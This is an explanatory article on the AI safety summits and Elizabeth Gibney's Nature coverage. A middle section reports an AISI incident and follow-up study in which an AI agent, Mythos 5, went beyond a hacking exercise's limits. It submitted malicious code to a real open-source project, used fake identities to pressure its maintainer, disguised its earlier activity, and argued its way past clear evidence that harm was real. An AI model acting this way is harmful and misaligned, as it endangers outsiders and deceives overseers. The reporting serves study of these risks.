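# Elizabeth Gibney's reporting for Nature on the AI safety summits

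## Who is Elizabeth Gibney, and what has she reported on the AI summits?

Elizabeth Gibney is a senior reporter at the scientific journal *Nature*, where she writes about physics, artificial intelligence and science policy. She may have written a *Nature* report on the first international AI summit.

The summits are a series of government-led meetings on AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Seoul followed in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and Wikipedia's article *AI Safety Summit 2023* lists Geneva as the next host. The Bletchley meeting concentrated on frontier AI. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* quotes British documents from before the summit, which defined this as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many different kinds of work and are at least as able as the most advanced models of the day. The definition has no fixed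 threshold, so the category moves as models improve, and the leading systems of 2023 have long since dropped out of it. The British government worried about people misusing such models and about loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts outside human direction and nobody can regain control of it.

### Career and AI reporting

Gibney wrote about particle physics before she reported on AI. According to her speaker's biography for the ScienceWriters conference, she earned a degree in natural sciences from Cambridge and a master's in science communication from Imperial College London, then spent two years as a staff writer at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. She then worked for *Times Higher Education* and two science policy publications, *Research Fortnight* and *Research Europe*, and joined *Nature* in 2013 as a physical sciences reporter. Her subjects there, according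 to the biography, range from quantum physics to Brexit. *Scientific American*, which republishes some of her *Nature* stories, calls her a senior physics reporter, and most of the stories it has republished are about clocks, colliders and quantum mechanics.

She nevertheless writes about AI often. Of forty *Nature* pieces under her name from early 2024 to spring 2025, eleven have AI in the headline. Two of these are about government. "What the EU's tough AI law means for research and ChatGPT" covers the European Union's AI Act, and "UK's new science minister on budget battles, Brexit and AI leadership" is about Patrick Vallance, whose appointment she had reported a couple of months earlier. The rest are mostly about the technology and its effects on scientists. They cover whether AI companies have trained their models on researchers' papers ("Almost certainly", according to the headline),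 which companies publish the most highly cited work, what happens to models that learn from other models' output, and how Google marks AI-generated text with an invisible watermark.

Her later AI stories include "Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper", on the first peer-reviewed study of a model that a Chinese start-up made for $300,000. Another, "Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper", covers a study in which people asked mainstream chatbots to help with academic fraud. Some chatbots resisted more than others.

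### The summit record

The *Nature* report from the Bletchley week is titled "The world's week on AI safety: powerful computing efforts launched to boost research". The description of it here is second-hand, taken from a short notice by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre whose director of strategy, Helen Toner, commented for the article.

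According to CSET, the article covered events in the United States and Britain. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order directing federal agencies on how to guide and regulate AI. The summit, led by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, began two days later and produced the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk. Both governments had also committed to an AI research resource, which is publicly funded computing power that researchers can use over the cloud.

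The headline puts computing first, and Toner's comments explain why that matters to a scientific journal. She called AI "a branch of science that relies heavily on expensive computing infrastructure". For about five years, she said, a major trend in research had been that "you can get better performance from AI systems just by scaling them up", which costs money. A bigger model needs more processors running for longer, so university groups without large budgets cannot train one and may struggle even to run experiments on how it behaves. Public computing power narrows the gap between these groups and better-funded ones.

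How much the "computing efforts" in the headline improve "AI safety" depends on what researchers do with their time on the machines, since the same processors can serve a group looking for a model's faults or a group trying to make a model more capable. Toner's comments, at least those that CSET reproduces, are about the cost of doing any research at all.

CSET does not name the reporter, and Gibney's byline on the article is unconfirmed. An interest in what policy means for working scientists fits her AI coverage, but it is weak evidence that she wrote the article because it would fit almost anyone on *Nature*'s news desk.

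A search found no reports by her on the Seoul or Paris summits. The forty headlines from 2024 and 2025 span the dates of both meetings but mention neither, and none of the two dozen or so articles in Scientific American's selection is about a summit. This is weak evidence at best, because Scientific American carries only some of her work and the list of forty may have gaps. The list also starts too late to settle the question about Bletchley.

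### Her scepticism about AI scheming

In a 2025 post on the social network Bluesky, however, Gibney described herself as "pretty sceptical about 'AI scheming'", a subject close to the loss-of-control worry at Bletchley. (The quotation comes from an aggregator's copy of the post.) Her reasons were that people anthropomorphise easily and that experiments often tell the AI to misbehave.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) define scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", meaning goals other than those people intended for the system. A system that did this well could pass its safety tests and act differently later, which is why scheming matters to people worried about loss of control.

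Some researchers in the field support Gibney's point about anthropomorphism. Summerfield and several co-authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. They compare research on scheming with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could master human language. They think the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals and relied too much on anecdote, and that people who study AI should learn from that.

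Her complaint about instructions concerns experimental design. If a researcher tells a model to pursue some goal at any cost, or to play a deceitful character, and the model then deceives someone, the result may show only that the model follows instructions. The chatbots in her story on academic fraud are a clear example, because the users had asked for the fraud. To learn whether a model deceives people without being told to, researchers need a case in which it had no such instructions.

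AISI came across something similar in July 2026, the year after Gibney's post. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge for AI agents 122 times on a practice network, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The worst was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

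AISI writes that the agent "was never instructed to deceive". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt, which sets up a capture-the-flag contest, a common security exercise in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The prompt tells the model to keep trying different methods if the first one fails. The model's task notes list a few parts of the practice network as out of bounds, but AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security).

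Nobody asked the agents to deceive, but parts of the set-up made misbehaviour more likely. The task was hacking, and AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. AISI concedes that these choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. It adds that the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

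The follow-up study came out on 23 October. AISI (2026) introduced it in a post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Järviniemi and colleagues give the full results. Their main experiment bears closely on Gibney's complaint because it varies what the model has been told. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved. They also added up to 16 clarifications, among them that the internet was live, that the maintainer was a real outsider and that an attack would have consequences for real people. They then let the model continue, using a simulator in place of the internet.

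With about four clarifications in place, Mythos 5, when asked directly, usually answered correctly that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed with an order not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model misbehaved because someone told it to. It also shows that an explicit prohibition can be effective, since the order stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs and the original exercise had no such order. But if a model has already said that an attack would hurt a stranger and still needs a specific ban to stop it, it has a problem that the wording of the task does not explain.

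Summerfield and colleagues criticize the field for relying on anecdotes, and even a closely examined incident is open to that criticism. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target and a record of failed attempts so far. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the remaining four models in 1% or less. If the set-up alone produced the attacks, these rates should be much closer to each other.

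The low scores call for some caution. Anthropic's newer models, which rarely or never attacked, were also much more likely to remark that they might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as people intend), so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's attacks, by contrast, may be weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting back were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not claim that their findings apply to tasks other than hacking.

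This behaviour is a doubtful case of scheming by the definition in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Mythos 5 acted covertly, using false identities and a disguised payload, but the researchers think it was most likely trying to finish the task that AISI had set, and they found no sign of a separate, hidden aim. A sceptic can accept that the model deceived people without being told to and still doubt that today's models pursue secret goals of their own.

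Gibney's worry about anthropomorphism is harder to answer with this evidence, partly because the study's main explanation uses a term from human psychology. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave poor arguments that the maintainer was a simulated character planted for the exercise. One common argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would be expected to have one too. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. They also found that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as its attack went on, although another model that reviewed the record judged that the new evidence pointed the other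 way in 18 of 25 runs.

Anyone can count a one-sided pattern of errors, whatever it is called. The claim about what causes the pattern is weaker, because it relies heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which the researchers have no clear way to verify. They also had no access to details of how Anthropic trained the model. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model complete its tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

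## What did the Bletchley Park summit produce, and what did scientists make of it?

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit issued a declaration on AI risk, reached an understanding with companies about testing models and commissioned a scientific report. Britain promised its researchers far more computing power. AISI, whose hacking challenge led to the attacks of July 2026, also grew out of the summit. None of this legally bound any government or company, although some of it came with money and staff.

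### The Declaration and the testing plan

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the summit's first day. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, in the most capable models. They wrote that part of the problem is that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the dangers hard to predict. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

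The promises that follow this warning are mild. The governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Each country may make its own policy to suit its circumstances. The Declaration has no inspections or penalties, and the only future action it sets a date for is a second meeting in 2024. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, took the word "encourage" as a sign that governments were continuing with voluntary regulation, which he thought "very likely to be insufficient". He pointed out that Biden's executive order used existing American law to impose binding requirements.

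A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China had agreed to the Declaration but was not in this group. The participants accepted that developers must test their own models and that governments should see that outsiders also test them, before and after release. But governments only "plan" to invest in testing and share results. The statement does not specify how much access testers should get or what happens if a model does badly.

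British ministers later made this sound firmer than it was. In a statement to the UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they reported "a joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is more exact, stating that companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models. A company could keep that promise while disagreeing with a government about which tests were appropriate. Some participants suggested going further, by turning voluntary commitments into law or presuming a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise. The summit left both ideas for later meetings.

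### Two institutes and a report

Sunak launched the UK AI Safety Institute the same day. It was a permanent version of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. The government promised to fund the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until 2030, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

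The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the new body three jobs: testing advanced AI, doing basic safety research and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its first tests would look at four things:

- whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or obtain weapons
- what harm it might do to society, for example through bias or manipulation
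- how well its safeguards stand up to attack
- whether it has abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

The institute could not make anyone take these tests. It was not a regulator, did not certify models as safe and had no say over their release. It also relied on companies for access to their models. The leading developers had already promised the Taskforce priority access, but the government wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all praised the plan in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Although they remained free to refuse access later, their praise probably made refusing more embarrassing.

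The American institute was at an earlier stage. In the week of the summit, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced that the government would create it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It would help develop standards for testing models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content and give researchers places to run tests. It would also support the department's work under Biden's order, which was the source of any duties on companies.

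The countries at Bletchley also backed a "State of the Science" report, which later became the International AI Safety Report. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) required Bengio's group to summarise existing research on frontier AI, identify gaps and publish before the next summit. The group could not recommend policies. This probably made the report easier for so many governments to support, but it also left them with no recommendations to accept or reject. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Trager compared the report to those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but said that the work would have to be faster.

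### The computing pledges

The computing efforts in *Nature*'s headline were the most expensive promise of the week. Britain had set aside £100 million for an AI research resource in March 2023. On the first day of the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, raised this to £300 million. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* describes two machines:

| | Isambard-AI | Dawn |
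|---|---|---|
| Place | University of Bristol | University of Cambridge |
| Processors promised | 5,000 from Nvidia | More than 1,000 from Intel |
| Promised date | Summer 2024 | End of 2023 |

Isambard-AI would cost £225 million and perform more than 200 quadrillion calculations a second, ten times as many as Britain's fastest computer at the time. Researchers would be able to use it and Dawn at once through a shared cloud service. Together, the two machines would increase the country's AI supercomputing capacity at least thirtyfold, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. The increase was so large partly because Britain had so little capacity to begin with. Dawn alone, with about a thousand processors, would be the country's largest public AI cluster "by a significant margin".

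Some rough arithmetic illustrates Toner's point about the cost of scale. Suppose a university group wants to study a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. At two bytes each, these take up 140 gigabytes. A good AI chip in 2023 had about 80 gigabytes of memory, so the group needs two chips just to run the model. Training it further takes much more memory, because the computer must also store how to change each parameter and a record of recent changes. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes in total, which fills 14 chips. A careful experiment may repeat the training dozens of times, changing one thing each time.

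A smaller model is cheaper but may behave differently from a larger one. Renting access to a company's model is also cheaper, but outside researchers can usually see only its answers and cannot examine or alter its inner workings. Heba Sailem of King's College London told the Science Media Centre that universities lagged well behind industry in the size of model they could develop, so she wanted governments to invest in computing.

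The Taskforce and then the institute would have priority access to the new machines, but Donelan's announcement also mentioned using them for drug discovery, clean energy and climate modelling. It did not reserve a fixed share of time for safety work.

Britain built both computers, but late. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) confirmed that neither was fully operational in July 2024. Some early users got access to a small first phase of Isambard-AI late that year. The full system was ready in mid-2025 and opened to regular users that August, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. That was about a year after the promised date. The university calls the timetable "unusually compressed", which is fair by the standards of public supercomputers.

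The finished machine has more than 5,400 Nvidia chips, slightly more than the government had promised, and ranked sixth in Europe when insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA 'Isambard-AI' Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025) covered its launch. With Dawn, it brought Britain's capacity to 23 "AI exaflops", or 23 quintillion calculations a second, as the University of Bristol's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* puts it. This figure is not comparable with the 200 quadrillion in the original pledge, because AI exaflops count a quicker, less precise kind of arithmetic that is good enough for most AI work. By December 2026, Isambard-AI ranked 15th in the world, according to the columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*

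This first stage apparently cost less than the headline sum. Michael Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, puts the investment at £250 million.

According to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 scrapped £1.3 billion of supercomputing money, then changed its mind and found £750 million for a new machine in Edinburgh. The Edinburgh centre, EPCC (2026), expects the machine to enter service in early 2028. The government also put £36 million into a sixfold increase in computing power at Cambridge, due by spring 2026, and Narayan says the whole research resource will grow twentyfold by 2030.

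The reasons for buying computers have also changed. In 2023 Donelan presented the computers as a way to make AI safe. Olson discusses Isambard-AI mainly as a step towards "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to run its own AI if another country cuts off its access. This became a practical worry in June 2026, when the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

Biden ordered the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, to start a pilot of the United States' own research resource. The pilot opened in January 2024 and gave researchers time on computers that federal agencies and companies already had, so they did not have to wait for a new national machine.

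### What scientists thought

Many scientists published their reactions within days, on their universities' websites or through the Science Media Centre, a British press office that collects expert comments for journalists. These comments are separate from Gibney's *Nature* report.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, was among the most pleased. He told the Science Media Centre that it was "tremendously heartening" to see countries including Kenya, the United States and China agree that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. He gave his reasons in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*. He said that models were still improving with scale, as Toner also noted, and that people sometimes discovered new models' abilities only months after release. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did not frighten him much, but another jump of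 the same size might.

He did not think the Declaration was enough. Just before the summit, he and his colleagues had compared the safety policies of six large AI companies with the British government's 42-point list of good practice. No company met every standard. None had prepared responses to a worst-case scenario, and none let outsiders scrutinise its training data. He wanted regulators to have the power to step in while a company was still developing a model, as they can with new medicines.

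Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote for the university that "agreeing that AI is risky is no progress" because everyone knew that already. She would count the summit as a success only if it led to a binding agreement. Her colleague John Tasioulas also thought the Declaration largely symbolic, but considered China's presence perhaps the summit's biggest achievement, since global rules would need China's participation. That seems a fair but limited answer to Véliz, because China was absent from the testing plan a day later.

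A second group thought the summit focused on the wrong risks. Rashik Parmar, head of BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, told the Science Media Centre that disinformation was "more pressing than speculation about existential risk". He expected "personalised fake news" at the next election, though he praised the Declaration for covering disinformation. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was harsher. He argued that researchers had spent a decade working out how to deal with the harms of existing AI, and that governments were using frontier AI as an excuse to avoid regulating those harms.

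Some fresh evidence supported the worry about disinformation. Adrian Smith, then president of the Royal Society, described an exercise the society had held the week before, in which postgraduate students in health and climate science tried to get round the safeguards on Meta's Llama 2 model. Within a few hours they had it producing false scientific claims about climate change and COVID-19.

In its summary, the UK government replied that dealing with frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with dealing with present ones, and Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed. This is true in principle, but ministers have limited time, and Mittelstadt complained that they had spent it on talks about future models while putting off laws for current ones. Nicole Wheeler, who studies AI and biological risks at the University of Birmingham, gave a better answer before the meeting, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction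 to the UK AI Safety Summit*. She argued that two days could not cover everything, and that the frontier problems had emerged suddenly, were relatively neglected and needed several countries to act together. She also argued that governments could not wait to see large-scale harm before responding.

The critics disagreed about what the Declaration emphasised. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought it focused more on the distant prospect of human-level AI than on urgent problems such as bias. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London welcomed it for moving away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". Jack Stilgoe, a frequent critic of talk about existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by its range, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. Each could find support in the text, which mentions bias, privacy and fairness near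 the beginning and never uses the word "existential", but ends with a programme of work about frontier AI.

The third worry was about who took part in the summit. Peta Masters, a computer scientist, argued in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that leading developers gain from exaggerating both the abilities and the dangers of their products, because governments that find the technology mysterious and frightening will leave decisions to the few firms that claim to understand it. Felipe Thomaz, a marketing scholar at Oxford, suspected that big companies had lobbied for safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. But he based this on the assumption that new products would need government approval, which neither the summit nor Biden's order required.

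Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management at Oxford, shared some of this concern but defended the summit. He told the University of Oxford that future talks must not be "captured by the existing tech giants", but he called Bletchley "a good start" because he said the alternative was no meeting at all. He said countries had come to depend a generation earlier on technology built without security in mind, and he did not want them to repeat the mistake.

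A danger can be real even if some people have an interest in exaggerating it, and academics with no product to sell had raised the same concerns. The government's other reply was the institute. Until then, as Sunak put it, the companies had been left to "mark their own homework". Public testers who publish their findings can check whether a company is understating or exaggerating how dangerous or capable its model is. Masters's objection still applies to the arrangement Britain chose, since the testers could examine only what the companies agreed to show them.

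Jakob Foerster, an engineering professor at Oxford, wanted to reduce that dependence by having universities build leading AI themselves. He wrote that public institutions should be "a key player" in the field, not just its referee, and called for drastically more support for large-scale public research.

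## What changed at the Seoul and Paris summits and afterwards?

The focus of the summits shifted away from the dangers of frontier AI within fifteen months of Bletchley. In Seoul, in May 2024, governments still concentrated on those dangers and persuaded companies to promise to set their own safety rules. In Paris, in February 2025, most leaders preferred to talk about investment. The testing and scientific work that began at Bletchley continued, but largely outside the summits. Gibney did not write any of the accounts quoted below.

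### The promises made in Seoul

Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May. Bengio's group had an interim version of its scientific report ready in time. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, wrote an article for the defence think tank RUSI, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, that counts this as progress. He writes that one of Bletchley's aims was to make the study of frontier risks more rigorous.

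On the first day of the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The Chinese company Zhipu.ai also signed, although China had stayed out of the testing plan at Bletchley.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company would set thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced, and explain what it would do if a model came close to one. For example, a company might decide that none of its models should be able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If tests showed that a new model could, the company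 would add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers, and test again. If no safeguard brought the risk below the threshold, the company had promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The commitments were voluntary. Companies were supposed to take advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but they did not need anyone's approval. They could also keep commercially sensitive details from the public. Bengio welcomed the commitments but told the UK government that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether a company was doing enough. This is probably their main value, since outsiders can catch a company ignoring a threshold it has published.

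*France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing by Laura Caroli for the Washington think tank CSIS, says that many of the companies published their frameworks on time, so they at least partly kept this promise. More organisations had signed by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Several of the original sixteen later reported on their safety practices to the OECD under a separate G7 code of conduct, as Rachovitsa notes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because the same company chooses the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

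Governments made a softer promise. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they "set the ambition" of developing proposals with companies and academics before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no such proposals.

### The experts' warning

On 20 May, the day before the Seoul summit opened, the journal *Science* published a warning from 25 experts, including Bengio, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called society's response "incommensurate" with the rapid progress that many experts expected.

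They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, as aircraft makers do, by presenting a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. This was partly because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one proves little, since the model may show the ability in a slightly different setting or after some extra training. They also wanted strict rules to take effect automatically once AI reached certain abilities, and governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. They called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

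Until the laws were ready, the experts wanted companies to state which safety measures they would take if a model turned out to have particular dangerous abilities. Companies accepted a version of this stopgap in the Seoul commitments a day later, but governments did not commit to the laws meant to replace it.

Another complaint was the lack of money. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* compares the American AI safety institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The comparison is loose, since the FDA regulates a vast range of products, but $10 million was very little for testing models that cost far more than that to train.

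The experts also wrote that only "an estimated 1-3%" of AI publications were about safety. They cited two outside counts for this figure, one co-written by Ashwin Acharya, who was also among the 25 experts.

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Toner, who also commented for *Nature*, and Acharya used a map that groups research papers into clusters by which papers cite each other. A keyword search found 42 possible clusters, and they kept eight after reading samples of titles and abstracts. The eight covered whether AI systems fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, how models work inside, and how to teach a system what people want. They held 15,197 papers, about 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters. Toner and Acharya called the study exploratory because some of the papers were not about safety and their search had probably missed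 some that were.

The second count came from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to CSET. As ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains, staff labelled articles as safety research or not, and ETO used those labels to build a program to sort the rest. ETO deliberately defined safety research broadly, including work on bias and on explaining a model's decisions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 such articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of AI research. The experts seem to have chosen a rounded range that leaves some margin around these two figures.

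ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used data to the end of 2023, found that the share was still about 2%. The yearly number of safety articles had roughly quadrupled since 2018, but the rest of the field had grown too. Two more recent counts looked only at leading conferences and found higher shares. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* ran the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three machine-learning conferences since 2019 through a language model. The other, *Brainrot* (2026), also covered computational linguistics conferences.

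| Count | Papers examined | Share about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | 1.9 million papers in AI clusters | Less than 1% |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three leading conferences | 1.0% in 2022, 8.3% in 2026 |
| *Brainrot* | Leading conferences, including linguistics | About 9% in 2022, about 12% in 2025 |

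The two conference counts overlap heavily but differ ninefold for 2022, presumably because they define safety differently. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its definition. The share still rises in both counts, so 1–3% is probably too low for the leading conferences today, though these publish only a small part of all AI research.

### Paris drops the subject

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to CSIS, "action" mostly meant getting people to use AI. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, then announced €200 billion for Europe. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was "not here to talk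 about AI safety" and criticised European technology laws.

The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. The signatories wanted to give poorer countries better access to AI, prevent a few firms from dominating the market, and limit the technology's effect on the environment. They announced a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, which its founding members launched at the summit. They also promised a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, but set no date for it.

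On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments and said they would keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They did not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm, loss of control or the companies' thresholds. Nor did they mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, the dangers that had most worried governments at Bletchley. The statement, like those of earlier summits, covers only civil uses of AI, according to the note at the top of Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025).

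Sources disagree about how many signed. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, 60 in total. BOOM's *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration* gives 58 because it counts only countries. CSIS gives 61, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. The higher totals probably include countries that joined later, since BOOM mentioned that more might. Sixty is the best-supported number because it comes with a full list of names.

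Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not say enough about national security. Another told Reuters that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. The Americans gave no immediate reason, but CSIS reports that they disliked the statement's emphasis on international institutions, inclusivity and the environment.

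Britain's stated reason is close to what safety researchers were saying, but Rachovitsa, a law scholar at Nottingham, sees the refusal as part of a British turn towards American priorities. Both explanations may be true. In his RUSI article, Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. If so, they got only the first omission, because the statement discusses the other two subjects.

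The summit also made little use of the report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Bengio's group published the first full International AI Safety Report a week before Paris. About 100 experts wrote it, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD sent representatives to an advisory panel. Rachovitsa summarises its three categories of risk:

- malicious use, such as cyberattacks or manipulating public opinion
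- malfunctions, including unreliable answers, bias and loss of control
- systemic risks, such as job losses, damage to the environment and dependence on a few companies

Bengio's group produced the report promised at Bletchley. It covered the existing harms that critics said Bletchley had neglected, as well as more extreme risks, so a summit about jobs and inclusion could have drawn on it. Instead, the Paris organisers put discussion of it in a back room, as both Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describe. Presentations of the companies' safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city. The Paris signatories did not mention the report. Bengio's group issued a second edition in 2026.

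### Three verdicts on Paris

Russell had read a leaked draft of the statement and called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The final text was identical, according to Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI to match human abilities by 2027, or almost certainly by 2030. Russell's complaint is strong because a government can think such a forecast worth preparing for without being sure it is right.

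Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, welcomed the change of subject in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). He argued that fears of AI escaping human control had always distracted governments from real dangers, including biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks. He regretted that Britain and the United States had not signed, because he thought their signatures would have helped push the "speculative" risks aside for good.

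MacCarthy still wanted public institutes to test the most capable models, so he and Russell were closer on policy than their language suggests. The Paris statement also ignored most of MacCarthy's own list, which undermines his welcome. His dismissal of loss of control looks less convincing since AISI's exercise of July 2026, although the agents in it were very far from threatening humanity.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, attended as delegates and had a different objection. They thought talk of an AI "arms race" led governments to court a handful of firms that already controlled the infrastructure and the routes to customers. They supported France's plan for public-interest AI but expected it to fail unless governments also dealt with that concentration of power. They also wanted workers to have a decisive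 say in whether and how employers use AI. They had some grounds for complaint in Paris, where the signatories said they would avoid "market concentration" but set out no measures for doing so, and the week's biggest announcements were about investment.

### The institutes after Paris

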